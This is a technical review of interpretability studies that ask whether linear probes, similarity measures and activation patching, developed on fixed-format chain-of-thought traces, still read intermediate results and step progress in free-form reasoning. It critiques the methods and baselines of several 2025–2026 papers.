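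Liu and colleagues compared the dependencies marked by three annotator models. They calculated an F1 score for each pair of models, which is twice the number of dependencies both models marked, divided by the sum of the two models' counts. The scores were high, between 0.92 and 0.95, but the responses already had numbered steps, so the comparison doesn't test the grouping of free text. The three models may also make the same mistakes. A safer procedure is to have the annotator copy the exact words that state each result, let a program check that those words occur in the trace, and check a sample by hand.

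### Labels, tokens and splits

After finding a result, the researcher should label it by what it represents, such as "eggs left after breakfast", rather than as "the result of step 1", because step 1 gives 13 in one solution and 7 in another. The value in the text and the correct value also need separate labels, because they can differ even when the final answer is correct. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, dancers swap partners and Llama 3 8B correctly concludes that Bob ends up with Helga, but it pairs him with Lola after the second swap, when his partner should be Sam. The free-form and fixed-format traces should also contain similar proportions of each value, or the values in one set will be easier to guess.

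Choosing which token to probe is harder in free-form reasoning. In a fixed format, the value comes right after "=", but after "leaves" the model could write "13", "her with 13" or "only 13". The nearest equivalent of the equals sign is the token immediately before the value, which a researcher can find only after the model has written the sentence. Probing the end of the clause as well shows whether the value can still be decoded later, although the probe may then be reading only a copy of the written value.

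When the data is split by question, as is usual, both traces of a question must go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a probe could train on the bracketed solution to the egg problem and do well on the prose version just by recognising the problem. The layer must be chosen on questions outside the test set, because picking the best of 32 test scores would overstate how well the probe works. The fixed-format and free-form probes also need the same number of training examples.

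### Four ways to train and test

With two kinds of trace there are four combinations of training and test data. Testing a probe on the other kind of trace without retraining it is called transfer, and training a new probe there is called refitting. All the accuracies in this table are invented:

| Training → test | Form or position changed | Harder to read in free text | Same code in both | Transfer in one direction |
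|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed → fixed | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| free → free | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| fixed → free | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| free → fixed | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

In the first two columns, the probe trained on fixed-format traces drops from 0.92 to 0.60 on free text. Someone who ran only this transfer test couldn't tell the two cases apart. The free → free score separates them, because the drop has two parts:

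$$A_{\text{fixed}\to\text{fixed}} - A_{\text{fixed}\to\text{free}} = (A_{\text{fixed}\to\text{fixed}} - A_{\text{free}\to\text{free}}) + (A_{\text{free}\to\text{free}} - A_{\text{fixed}\to\text{free}})$$

The first bracket is the loss that remains after refitting the probe, and the second is the loss that refitting recovers. In the first column, 0.32 = 0.04 + 0.28, so little information is lost, but its form or position has changed. In the second column, 0.32 = 0.30 + 0.02, so even a new probe can't read the value well. With 500 test questions, a difference of 0.04 is only about two standard errors, while 0.28 is more than ten.

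In the third column, transfer works almost as well as refitting in both directions, which suggests that the value has much the same form in both kinds of text. In the fourth, the probe trained on free text also works on equations, but the probe trained on equations fails on free text. That could happen if the equation probe relied on some feature of the equals sign, while the varied wording of free text forced the other probe to use features that both kinds of text share.

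To tell whether a value has changed position or form, the researcher can run the fixed-format probe on neighbouring tokens of the free text. If accuracy recovers at one of them, the value was at a different position. The researcher should test the free-form probe on the same set of tokens, because if it is tested at only one, a value that has merely moved will look lost, as in the second column.

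The simplest change of form is a constant offset. Suppose every hidden state in free text equals its fixed-format counterpart plus the same vector *d*. The probe's scores become

$$W(h + d) + b = (Wh + b) + Wd$$

so each label gains or loses a fixed amount whatever the value is, and this can change which label wins. Subtracting the mean hidden state from each set removes the offset. If the probe still fails after that, the change is more complicated.

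A score of 0.60 can also be the average of a high score on some responses and a near-zero score on others. If 64.5 percent of the free-form responses use step markers, as in Sun and colleagues' data, a probe that is right on 92 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest scores 0.60 overall.

Even a high free → free score needs the usual baselines, including a classifier that sees only the words.

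### Comparing the hidden states directly

Two common measures compare hidden states without a probe. Cosine similarity takes a pair of vectors, such as the hidden state *a* before 13 in the equation and the hidden state *b* before 13 in the prose, and compares their directions:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two hidden states is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It depends on the whole vector, but a probe may need only a small part of it. For example, the two-entry hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of only 0.32, but a probe that reads only the first entry gives them the same output. The states (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a probe that reads the sign of the second entry gives them opposite labels.

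Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two whole sets. Put the fixed-format hidden states in the rows of a matrix *X* and their free-form counterparts in the same order in *Y*, then subtract the mean from every column. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when examples that lie close together in one set also lie close together in the other. A constant offset doesn't affect it, and neither does rotating one set or multiplying it by a constant.

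Rotation, however, can make a probe fail. Suppose digits lie on a circle, as they seem to in Gemma 2 2B, and each digit is one place, or 36 degrees, further around it in free text than in the fixed format. CKA is then 1, and the cosine between matching points is 0.81. But the fixed-format probe classifies every digit as its neighbour and scores 0, while a probe refitted on free text works as well as the original. In this case, CKA would reveal a shared structure that transfer misses.

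The two formats may share a code for the value even when CKA is low, because CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and these may reflect wording. Sun and colleagues found a mean cosine similarity of about 0.41 and a CKA of about 0.48 between their fixed-format and free-form hidden states, but their probes for step number transferred well.

CKA can also be high for unrelated data when there are few examples. Two unrelated sets of 500 random vectors with 4,096 entries each score about 0.89. Shuffling the rows of *Y* and recalculating CKA shows how much of a score comes from this effect. CKA also depends on pairing the examples correctly, and pairing "Step 3" of a fixed-format response with the third paragraph of a free-form one may match two different steps.

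### When the format changes the reasoning

Asking a model for a fixed format can change its calculation, whereas the comparison so far has assumed that both traces contain the same one. Lee and colleagues made 144 comparisons between structured and free-form answers from their six open-weight models. Structured answers were worse in 72 comparisons and better in 4, counting only statistically significant differences. Qwen3 8B solved 84.0 percent of a set of competition math problems in free form. Its score was 9.1 points lower when it was asked for JSON, and 15.6 points lower when constrained decoding also enforced the format. On average across models, asking for the format did more harm than enforcing it.

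The structured answers were shorter in 71 percent of about 110,000 pairs, with a median difference of 162 tokens, so they probably omit some intermediate results. Models gave wrong structured answers to about a quarter of the questions they solved in free form. These errors were least common when the two answers had similar lengths. Sometimes a format removes the reasoning altogether. Under enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of the calculation. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a rigid format can make models with fewer than 3 billion parameters put partial arithmetic in field names and quoted strings.

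Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when they were asked to use a format but not forced to, so the loss isn't inevitable. But the reasoning can change even when accuracy stays the same or improves. GPT-5.4 nano gained 7.4 to 13.5 points on logic puzzles, apparently because the template led it to work through the constraints more reliably.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Let *x* be the prompt, *R* the reasoning and *Y\** the correct answer, and let $Z_t$ be the probability that the model gives, at the *t*-th token of that answer, to all the tokens the format allows. Blocking the other tokens changes the probability of the correct answer to

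$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall, provided the format permits that answer. This result assumes that the reasoning *R* is fixed. Constraining the reasoning itself can help or hurt. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6 points.

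Their argument therefore doesn't guarantee that fixed-format and free-form traces contain the same computation. One solution is to have another model rewrite each free-form trace in the fixed format without changing its steps, then run the original model over both texts. The calculation stays the same, but the original model didn't write the fixed-format version, so the probes test how it represents a given solution rather than how it produces one.

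Liu and colleagues provide a rare example of a measurement repeated without the format. They studied the model's predictions, not its hidden states. Their score for unfaithfulness is

$$\mathrm{Unfaith} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

where $D_1$ is how much the model's predictions change when it sees only the steps that logically support what it is writing, instead of all earlier steps, and $D_2$ is how much they change when it loses the supporting steps as well. The main experiments required numbered steps, each with a subgoal, its reasoning and a result. The repeat required only a final-answer line. In both, Liu and colleagues also gave the model a hint that it was told not to mention, namely that an expert considered a particular answer correct. These are the scores for Qwen3 30B on math problems:

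| Unfaithfulness | Numbered steps | No prescribed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, no hint | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Final answer, with hint | 5.0% | 18.5% |
| Whole response, no hint | 17.7% | 27.8% |
| Whole response, with hint | 17.2% | 27.0% |

Liu and colleagues call the conclusions consistent, and in both formats the hint does raise the score for the final answer but not for the whole response. Without a hint, however, the final answer scores about three times as high in free form as in the numbered format. The numbered format may lower the score because its last "Result" line often contains everything needed for the answer.

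The choice of questions can affect such levels as much as the format does. Liu and colleagues also measure inefficiency, the share of the model's dependence on earlier steps that goes into steps that don't lead to the answer. With the same model, dataset and numbered-step prompt, inefficiency is 8.4 percent in one analysis and 35.6 percent in another that keeps only questions with usable responses under three different prompts. One of those prompts tells the model to expand on steps that don't lead to the answer, so the second analysis probably excludes most responses without such steps.

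The correlation between unfaithfulness and the model's uncertainty did change with the format. With numbered steps, it was 0.65 at the final answer and -0.12 for steps at least four links away from the answer. Without prescribed steps, it was 0.48 and 0.23, respectively. Different models annotated the two sets of responses, but they had agreed closely on the numbered responses, so the format is the more likely explanation for the change.

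## Whether probes trained on marked steps work on unmarked text

Sun and colleagues trained probes on fixed-format solutions, then tested them on other fixed-format solutions and, without retraining, on free-form ones. They did not train probes on free-form solutions. The probes predicted the number of the step the model was about to begin, not a value such as 13. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes transfer because the hidden states reflect progress through the reasoning rather than the layout of the text, but the free-form results support this less strongly than the accuracies suggest.

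### Decoding the step number

The experiments used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Base has had no instruction training, Instruct has learned to follow instructions, and R1-Distill is a reasoning model that learned from the chains of thought of a DeepSeek model. The fixed-format prompt asks for numbered steps and a marker such as "####" before the final answer. The egg problem would look like this:

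```
Step 1: 16 - 3 = 13
Step 2: 13 - 4 = 9
Step 3: 9 * 2 = 18
#### 18
```

Sun and colleagues took the hidden state at the token just before each "Step" and just before the answer marker. The state before "Step 3" comes at the end of step 2, after the 9. For every step number and layer, they trained a logistic probe to separate the states before that step from all the others.

The probe for Step 3 should output "yes" before the third step of any problem, regardless of the numbers in the problem. Even perfect accuracy at identifying step numbers therefore wouldn't show whether the intermediate result can be decoded.

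On fixed-format solutions, the probes for Step 1 had accuracy above 0.99 at every layer in all three models, and those for Step 2 reached that level by layer 2. Later steps needed more layers. For Step 5, accuracy at layer 0 ranged from 0.58 (Base) to 0.77 (R1-Distill), and it passed 0.90 only after layer 6. Accuracy for Steps 3 to 5 eventually came close to 1 in Base and Instruct, and was somewhat lower in R1-Distill but still above 0.90.

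The result for Step 1 is unsurprising because the token before "Step 1" is presumably the end of the prompt, which is the same for every problem, while all the other states follow text the model wrote. The probe for the answer marker may rely on a similar shortcut. At layer 0, where a hidden state contains little beyond the token itself, this probe was already over 99 percent accurate in R1-Distill, compared with 93 percent in Base and 80 percent in Instruct. Sun and colleagues attribute this to reasoning training, but R1-Distill may simply write a more distinctive token before the marker.

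Sun and colleagues argue that if the hidden states only encoded that a marker was coming, they would look alike whatever the step number. That is true, but after "Step" the model also has to write the number. To write the 3 in "Step 3", for example, it can find "Step 2:" earlier in the text through attention and add one. A probe that detects the upcoming 3 would do well without measuring any progress in the calculation.

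Sun and colleagues also don't report keeping all the states from one question together in either the training or the test data, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did. This probably matters little, because ignoring the grouping by question changed probe accuracy by at most 2 points in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Those probes predict how Gemma 2 9B responds after researchers alter its reasoning.

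### Other models, subjects and layouts

Probes trained on one version of Llama also worked on the other two. For Steps 2 to 5 and the answer marker, accuracy at the best layer was between 0.87 and 1.00. Choosing the best layer raises these figures. Only 17 of the 36 averages over all layers that Sun and colleagues list exceed 0.90, and six of those 17 are for Step 1, although they write that the averages mostly exceed 0.90.

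They take this transfer as further evidence that the probes track progress, because the models write solutions of different lengths, averaging 4.5 steps for Instruct, 6.6 for Base and 6.9 for R1-Distill. But a simple step count fits the result better. After two steps, a four-step solution is half finished and an eight-step solution is a quarter finished, yet the label is 3 in both. A probe that predicts both labels correctly is therefore tracking the number of earlier steps rather than the fraction of the work done.

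Sun and colleagues then tested the GSM8K probes on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and on MMLU, which covers many subjects. Both tests kept the "Step X:" format. For the free-form test, they used the responses that Instruct wrote without a prescribed format. Nearly two thirds of these had step markers anyway. In the rest, they took hidden states at the breaks between list items, paragraphs, lines or sentences, and counted the text between two breaks as a step. They don't explain how they located the answer when a response had no answer marker.

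The last column of this table is for a separate predictor of whether the final answer is correct:

| Test data | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Answer marker | Correctness (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, marked steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| MMLU, marked steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K, free form | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

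The hidden states for MMLU differ considerably from those for GSM8K, with a cosine similarity of about 0.54 and a CKA of about 0.60, but the probes for the early steps still work almost perfectly. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes don't rely on formatting. It is good evidence that they don't rely on subject matter, but both datasets have step markers, so it can't show that the probes would work without them.

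On free-form GSM8K, both the similarity (0.41 and 0.48) and the accuracy for Steps 1 to 4 are lower still. The probes were trained on the same kind of problems, so for those steps a new prompt lowers accuracy more than a new subject does. Markers in the text don't prevent this. When Instruct wrote "Step X:" without being asked to, the probe for Step 2 was right 85 percent of the time, as often as on responses without step markers. Sun and colleagues take such similar scores as a sign that the markers don't matter, but the probes could also be doing equally badly on both.

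### How often "no" is the right answer

An accuracy of 0.84 sounds high, but the correct output of each probe is "no" for most hidden states. Suppose the responses have *n* segments on average, and every segment supplies one state. Only one state per response belongs to Step 1, so a classifier that always outputs "no" has an accuracy of

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

For later steps the figure is at least as high, because some responses end before they get there. Sun and colleagues report *n* for each layout but not the class sizes, so the second column here is a calculation from *n*. The other columns are their best-layer accuracies:

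| Layout of the free-form response | Always "no", Step 1 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Step X:" | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Numbered list | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Paragraphs | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Separate lines | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
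| One block of text | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

In the three layouts without numbers, the Step 1 probe is about as accurate as a classifier that always outputs "no". Its accuracy hardly depends on the layer, averaging 0.82 for paragraphs and 0.87 for both lines and blocks over all 32 layers, as expected of a probe that outputs "no" almost everywhere. The probe would do this if it had learned to recognise the end of the prompt and the first boundary in these layouts instead comes after the first paragraph, line or sentence.

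The probes for Steps 2 to 5 do little better in these layouts. The clearest exceptions are for Step 5, where always answering "no" is also right more often than in the table. Across all responses without step markers, always answering "no" for Step 1 would be right 84 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues cite the same level on their project page, where they call the step regions robust to the prompt format because the probes consistently exceed 0.84 on free-form responses.

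This calculation assumes that the tests included every segment. If they included only the first five, the figure for Step 1 would be at most 0.80, and the probes would look better. The flat Step 1 scores make it more likely that every segment was included, but the class sizes would be needed to confirm this.

Two of the precautions that Sun and colleagues took don't solve the problem. During training they gave the rarer label more weight, which discourages a probe from always outputting "no". On text in another format, however, a shift in the hidden states can still push every score below the threshold for "yes". They also trained probes on shuffled labels, which scored only 0.59 on average. This is far too low a bar when the classes are unequal. If a fifth of the states should get a "yes", a probe that outputs "yes" at random for 35 percent of them is right

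$$0.2 \times 0.35 + 0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.59$$

of the time, while always outputting "no" would score 0.80.

When the classes are unequal in size, choosing the best layer by accuracy can favour the layer where the probe outputs "no" most often. In single blocks of text, the probe for Step 5 has an average accuracy of 0.67 across all layers but reaches 0.85 at the best one. When the response is split into separate lines, the best layer for Step 3 is layer 0, which is odd if the probe detects something that took several layers to form in the fixed format.

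The probes may still contain useful information. A good probe that correctly classifies 84 percent of the "yes" states and 84 percent of the "no" states would also have an accuracy of 0.84. Balanced accuracy, the average of those two percentages, would distinguish it from a classifier that always outputs "no", which would score 0.50. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* makes a similar comparison on balanced samples, where its probes beat the majority class by 13 to 29 points.

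The probe for the answer marker appears to transfer. It scores 0.94 to 0.96 in the three layouts without numbers, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for a baseline that always outputs "no". Instruct's hidden states therefore probably indicate that the final answer is coming, even in ordinary prose.

The labels in free text may also make the step probes look less accurate than they are. The free-form solution to the egg problem has two sentences, and the second calculates both the 9 and the 18. If each sentence counts as a step, a probe that correctly followed the calculation would disagree with the labels, so the free-form test can't rule out that the hidden states track progress.

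### Position as an alternative explanation

More tokens come before step 4 than before step 2, so a classifier given only a token's position could often predict the step number. Sun and colleagues don't report such a baseline. Jeong and colleagues included one when decoding types of reasoning operation. They divided each trace into 50 equal intervals and trained a classifier given only the intervals a passage occupied. It did well on operations that tend to come at a particular point, such as stating the final answer, but the probe on hidden states did better for every operation in all three models. They also tested the probe separately within each fifth of the trace to reduce the help it got from position.

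The same approach would work for step numbers. After 60 tokens, some solutions have reached their third step while others are still on their second. A probe that could tell them apart at that point would have to be using more than position. In the fixed format, it could still rely on the number of markers so far, so the test would have to use unmarked text.

Probes trained on free-form reasoning can predict roughly how far through it a token is. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divided the traces of reasoning models into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. The probes could do this from a single hidden state, though less well in longer traces, and adding hidden states from the end of the question didn't consistently help. This supports the idea that hidden states carry information about progress without step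 markers. But the probes were trained on the same kind of text they were tested on, and they predicted the share of the trace already written, which differs from the step number. Sun and colleagues don't report refitting a step-number probe on free-form responses, so we can't tell how much of the drop in their probes' performance refitting would recover.

### Why the correctness predictor loses more

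Sun and colleagues also trained a logistic classifier to predict whether Instruct's final answer would be correct. Its main inputs were the hidden state just before the answer marker and the change in the hidden state since the last step. On fixed-format GSM8K, its AUC averaged 0.83 across layers and reached 0.87 at layer 29.

AUC here means AUROC. A value of 0.87 means that if we pick a correct and an incorrect solution at random, the classifier gives the correct one the higher score 87% of the time. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on how common each class is, and a classifier that always gives the same output gets 0.5.

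On free-form GSM8K, the AUC fell to 0.60. In the fixed format, a classifier given only the number of steps reached 0.65. The contrast with the step-number probes is partly due to the different metrics. An accuracy of 0.84 on imbalanced classes could correspond to an AUC close to 0.5, so the step-number probes might also have lost most of their signal.

Sun and colleagues suggest that different tasks share the structure of the steps, while the signs of an error depend on the kinds of mistake in each task and the variety of solution paths. This plausibly explains the lower AUC on MATH-500 and MMLU. It explains less well why the AUC is lowest on free-form GSM8K, where the model and the type of problem are the same.

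A change in what the classifier measures could explain more of the drop. In the fixed format, it always compares the end of the reasoning with the start of the last marked step. In free text, the last segment may be one short sentence and there may be no answer marker, so the classifier's inputs can come from different points in the solution. A constant offset between the formats wouldn't cause the drop alone, since adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. Sun and colleagues don't report refitting this classifier on free-form responses either.

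In the fixed format, the AUC stayed at about 0.85 when Sun and colleagues balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions, so the signal does not come only from solution length. Predictions from logit-lens inputs, such as how strongly the model favoured its next token, reached only 0.77. Early steps had little predictive value, with the change between Steps 1 and 2 giving an average AUC of 0.63.

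In Sun and colleagues' averages over several training runs, the final state alone had an AUC of 0.859, and adding the change since the last step gave 0.853, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. These results don't support the conclusion on their project page that correctness lies in how the model reaches its final state and not in the state itself.

The predictor is still of some use. When Sun and colleagues inserted an extra step only where it predicted a wrong answer, the model corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions the predictor had flagged, but 14 correct solutions became wrong. The net gain was 12 questions out of 1,319.

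### Steering the model between steps

Sun and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. They averaged the states before each step over correct solutions, then moved a new solution's hidden state back towards this average path when it strayed too far. Accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.0 percent on six-step questions and from 67.7 to 75.4 percent on seven-step questions. It fell from 77.4 to 74.2 percent on eight-step questions and barely changed on shorter ones. The percentages imply groups of 171, 65 and 31 questions for six, seven and eight steps, so the changes amount to 13 more correct answers, 5 more and 1 fewer.

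This is some evidence that the hidden states between steps affect the answer, at least in longer solutions. It doesn't show that the step number specifically affects it, because the intervention moves each state along up to 32 directions, which may also encode values or confidence. A simpler intervention, which pushed the hidden states away from those that precede the final answer, raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4 to 38.2 percent, a gain of 9 questions out of 500.

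Sun and colleagues steered the model only in solutions with marked steps. They acknowledge that all their models have 8 billion parameters and belong to one family, and that open-ended reasoning or programming may produce different patterns. The free-form test was even narrower because it used only Instruct. R1-Distill, the one reasoning model in the study, always had instructions to number its steps.

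## Where the content of a step is held, by layer and token

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Layer Activation Dynamic of CoT via Knowledge Probe*, looked for the content of each reasoning step in solutions to mathematics and physics problems. They had four instruction-tuned models work in three labelled stages: extract the keywords, state the theorem that applies, and carry out the computation.

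Zhang and colleagues used probes to find where the hidden states encode the theorem, and attention knockout to trace how information moves between tokens. In each layer, attention gives the token at position *i* a weighted sum of information from the tokens up to that point:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, V h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the hidden state of token *j*, *V* is a matrix learned in training, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. Knockout sets chosen weights to zero. If the model's predictions then change, the blocked path was carrying information they depended on.

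Where information is held and how it moves differ by stage. In the later layers, keyword information gradually collects in the final token, which the model uses to predict the next token. The model encodes the theorem in the middle to late layers, and this information spreads in two phases. When the model puts numbers into the formula, the final token mostly extracts the first number directly, but for later numbers the model relies more on what other tokens have extracted. With speed = distance / time, for example, the final token might take the distance directly from the question but the time from another token that has already extracted it.

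Zhang and colleagues also tried a free-form prompt without the labelled fields and report "consistent qualitative trends". This is one of the few comparisons between formats that concern the content of a step. The abstract gives no figures for either setting, so the theorem could be much harder to decode without labels even if the trends are consistent. A model could also still go through the same three stages in the same order without the labels.

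### Values surface just before the model writes them

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) chains of equations such as `ab=51; da=2ab-21` and asked for 3da-79. The intermediate results are 102, 81 and 243. They applied the logit lens at every layer and token position and averaged the results over 500 problems. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared directly before the position where the model wrote it. When the model had to answer immediately, the whole chain appeared at the single answer position, with the earlier quantities in earlier layers and the answer in later ones.

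The last layers are bound to show a number just before the model writes it. The more informative result is that the values didn't show up strongly much earlier, such as while the model was still writing the first equation. This agrees with Kudo and colleagues' finding that values become decodable one by one as the model writes. But the examples in the prompt all used the same fixed format, so each written step fell at the same position in all 500 problems. In free prose, averaging across problems at each position would mix different steps together.

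In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) measured the layer at which the next value becomes readable. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, writing down the best sum for each cell along the way. In this version of the task, a single special token stood for each complete number. Linear probes at the token before each special token recovered no complete values in the early layers, and their accuracy rose rapidly around layer 20. A prediction with one wrong digit counted as a failure, so the early layers may hold part of the number.

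Zhu and colleagues then merged neighbouring values, so that the model had to do up to three operations between written values instead of one. Probes could still read one- and two-digit numbers, but accuracy on larger numbers fell to nearly zero. Evidently, a model can do only limited computation before it has to write something down.

### Moving one hidden state into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas used activation patching in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* to test whether a hidden state helps the model reach the answer. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K with two prompts. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and left the layout to the model, except for the line with the final answer. The other told the model to give the final number without showing any steps.

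They took the hidden state of each token in the reasoning, at about half the layers, and patched it into the same layer at the last token of the direct prompt. After each patch, the model generated up to 400 tokens. They counted a patch as successful if the last number in the output was the correct final answer, so these experiments do not test for intermediate results such as 13.

| Source of the patched state | Successful patches, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Successful patches, Qwen 2.5 7B (%) |
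|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| Middle layers | 31.4 | 27.9 |
| Late layers | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| Verbs | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| Entities, such as "Janet" or "ducks" | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Equals signs | 17.2 | 20.3 |
| Results, such as 13 in "16 - 3 = 13" | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| Operands, such as 16 and 3 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| First quarter of the reasoning | 33.6 | 36.0 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning | 22.0 | 23.2 |
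| No patch, direct prompt | 8.7 | 19.8 |

The last row gives the share of questions each model answered correctly from the direct prompt alone. With reasoning, Llama reached 84.6 percent and Qwen 89.2 percent.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas conclude that the information needed to solve the problem is concentrated in the middle to late layers and early in the reasoning, and that words carry more of it than mathematical symbols do. The rates for numbers are low even though a probe can read an intermediate result most easily around the place where the model writes it. In Qwen, patches from results and operands did worse than no patch. Both findings can hold because a state that makes the model write 13 lets a probe decode 13, but is a bad starting point for a run that should answer 18.

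### What a patch carries over

The high rates for words may arise because the patch makes the model reason in steps despite the instruction not to. The question is still in the prompt, so the model can then solve it afresh. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the patched state contains the solution, since it would be surprising if the state at "Janet", a few words into the reasoning, already held the answer of 18 dollars.

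The results for the last layer support this explanation. A patch there can directly change only the first token of the output, because no later layer processes the new state and attention at later tokens reads the states that enter a layer, not those that leave it. The unmodified model then generates the rest from the question, the instruction and the new token. Yet Qwen had its highest success rate, 35.3 percent, at the last layer. Llama's rate peaked at layer 17, where a patched state can pass on much more information, but that peak was no higher, at 32.7 percent.

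In one example printed in the paper, a patch labelled "increases", in the last layer of Llama, produced the output "increases the value of the house to $200,000", followed by the correct profit. Since a last-layer state determines the next token, the patched state must be the one from which the model wrote "increases", one position before the word. The output begins with the labelled word in all five printed examples with patches at layer 13 or above, and in none of the five at layer 11 or below.

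If the labels generally refer to the token the model is about to write, that token explains the differences between token roles. An answer that starts with a verb is likely to continue as an explanation, while one that starts with a number already satisfies the instruction and can stop. Between 69 and 81 percent of the patches from number tokens produced a bare answer. One control would be to start the direct answer with "increases" as ordinary text, without a patch, and measure how often the model gets the problem right.

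Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas also sorted the outputs by type. These are the main types for Llama:

| Output after the patch | First quarter: share of outputs (%) | First quarter: correct (%) | Last quarter: share of outputs (%) | Last quarter: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning in steps | 21.9 | 67.1 | 9.8 | 55.9 |
| Equations only | 19.5 | 56.0 | 15.3 | 48.2 |
| One shortened step | 8.6 | 40.0 | 5.9 | 32.7 |
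| Answer only | 32.9 | 9.1 | 48.6 | 15.3 |

Multiplying each share by its success rate shows what fraction of the correct answers came with some written working. It was about nine in ten for patches from the first quarter of the reasoning and two thirds for patches from the last quarter. When the model gave only an answer, it was right 9.1 percent of the time with first-quarter patches, hardly more often than without a patch, and 15.3 percent of the time with last-quarter patches. Some late states therefore seem to supply the final number, which the reasoning has often reached by then.

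Results under different output limits support the same conclusion. When the model was limited to fewer than 25 tokens, patches from the last quarter did best, although no single position and layer worked for many questions. When it could write more, patches from the single best position and layer in the first quarter solved 71 to 80 percent of the questions, compared with at most 24 percent for any other quarter. This is close to the 84.6 percent that Llama reaches with ordinary reasoning, which would be expected if an early patch simply starts the reasoning.

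In one of the paper's examples, the model solves a problem again after a patch. George has 200 bananas and 45 percent more pears than bananas. Llama originally calculated 0.145 × 200 = 29 pears and answered 229. After a patch labelled "find", it calculated 45 percent of 200, reached 290 pears and gave the right total, 490. The original calculation did not contain the right numbers, so the patched run probably worked them out from the question.

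### How strict the tests were

The paper's most prominent result is that at least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.5 percent of the questions for Llama and 99.7 percent for Qwen, including nearly all those where the original reasoning had failed. But each question had many chances. The reasoning averages 172 tokens in Llama according to the follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas, which over 16 layers makes about 2,750 patches per question. If each succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success would be

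$$1 - (1-p)^{2750}$$

which is already 99.6 percent when *p* is 0.2 percent. Even outputs classed as noise, mostly repeated tokens and stray symbols, contained the correct answer at least once for 29.2 percent of the questions.

Patches are not independent, and most questions had many successful ones. Among the questions that Llama's original reasoning got wrong, the median success rate was 8.1 percent, or over 200 successful patches. The recoveries are therefore rarely isolated accidents, but many fresh attempts at a problem would also produce repeated successes.

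Success rates were higher when the original reasoning had been correct. In random pairs of one question with correct reasoning and one with wrong reasoning, the former had the higher rate 82 percent of the time. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas think this suggests that correct reasoning contains more usable information. Alternatively, the questions with wrong reasoning may be harder, so a fresh attempt fails more often too.

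They also tested whether any disturbance of the direct run would have the same effect. On 100 questions, they took about 65,000 patches that had succeeded and replaced each hidden state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7 percent still led to the correct answer, compared with 67.0 percent when the vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original state. The content of the patched state clearly matters, but this control can't show which content, because a random vector contains neither the solution to the problem nor the signal to begin an explanation. A hidden state from the reasoning about a different question would be a better comparison, because it would contain only the signal.

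### Directions for single questions and whole tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas ran an experiment that comes close to this comparison. They divided the hidden states of each question's reasoning into those whose patch gave the correct answer, with mean $c^+$, and the rest, with mean $c^-$. They then combined the two into a direction for that question:

$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$$

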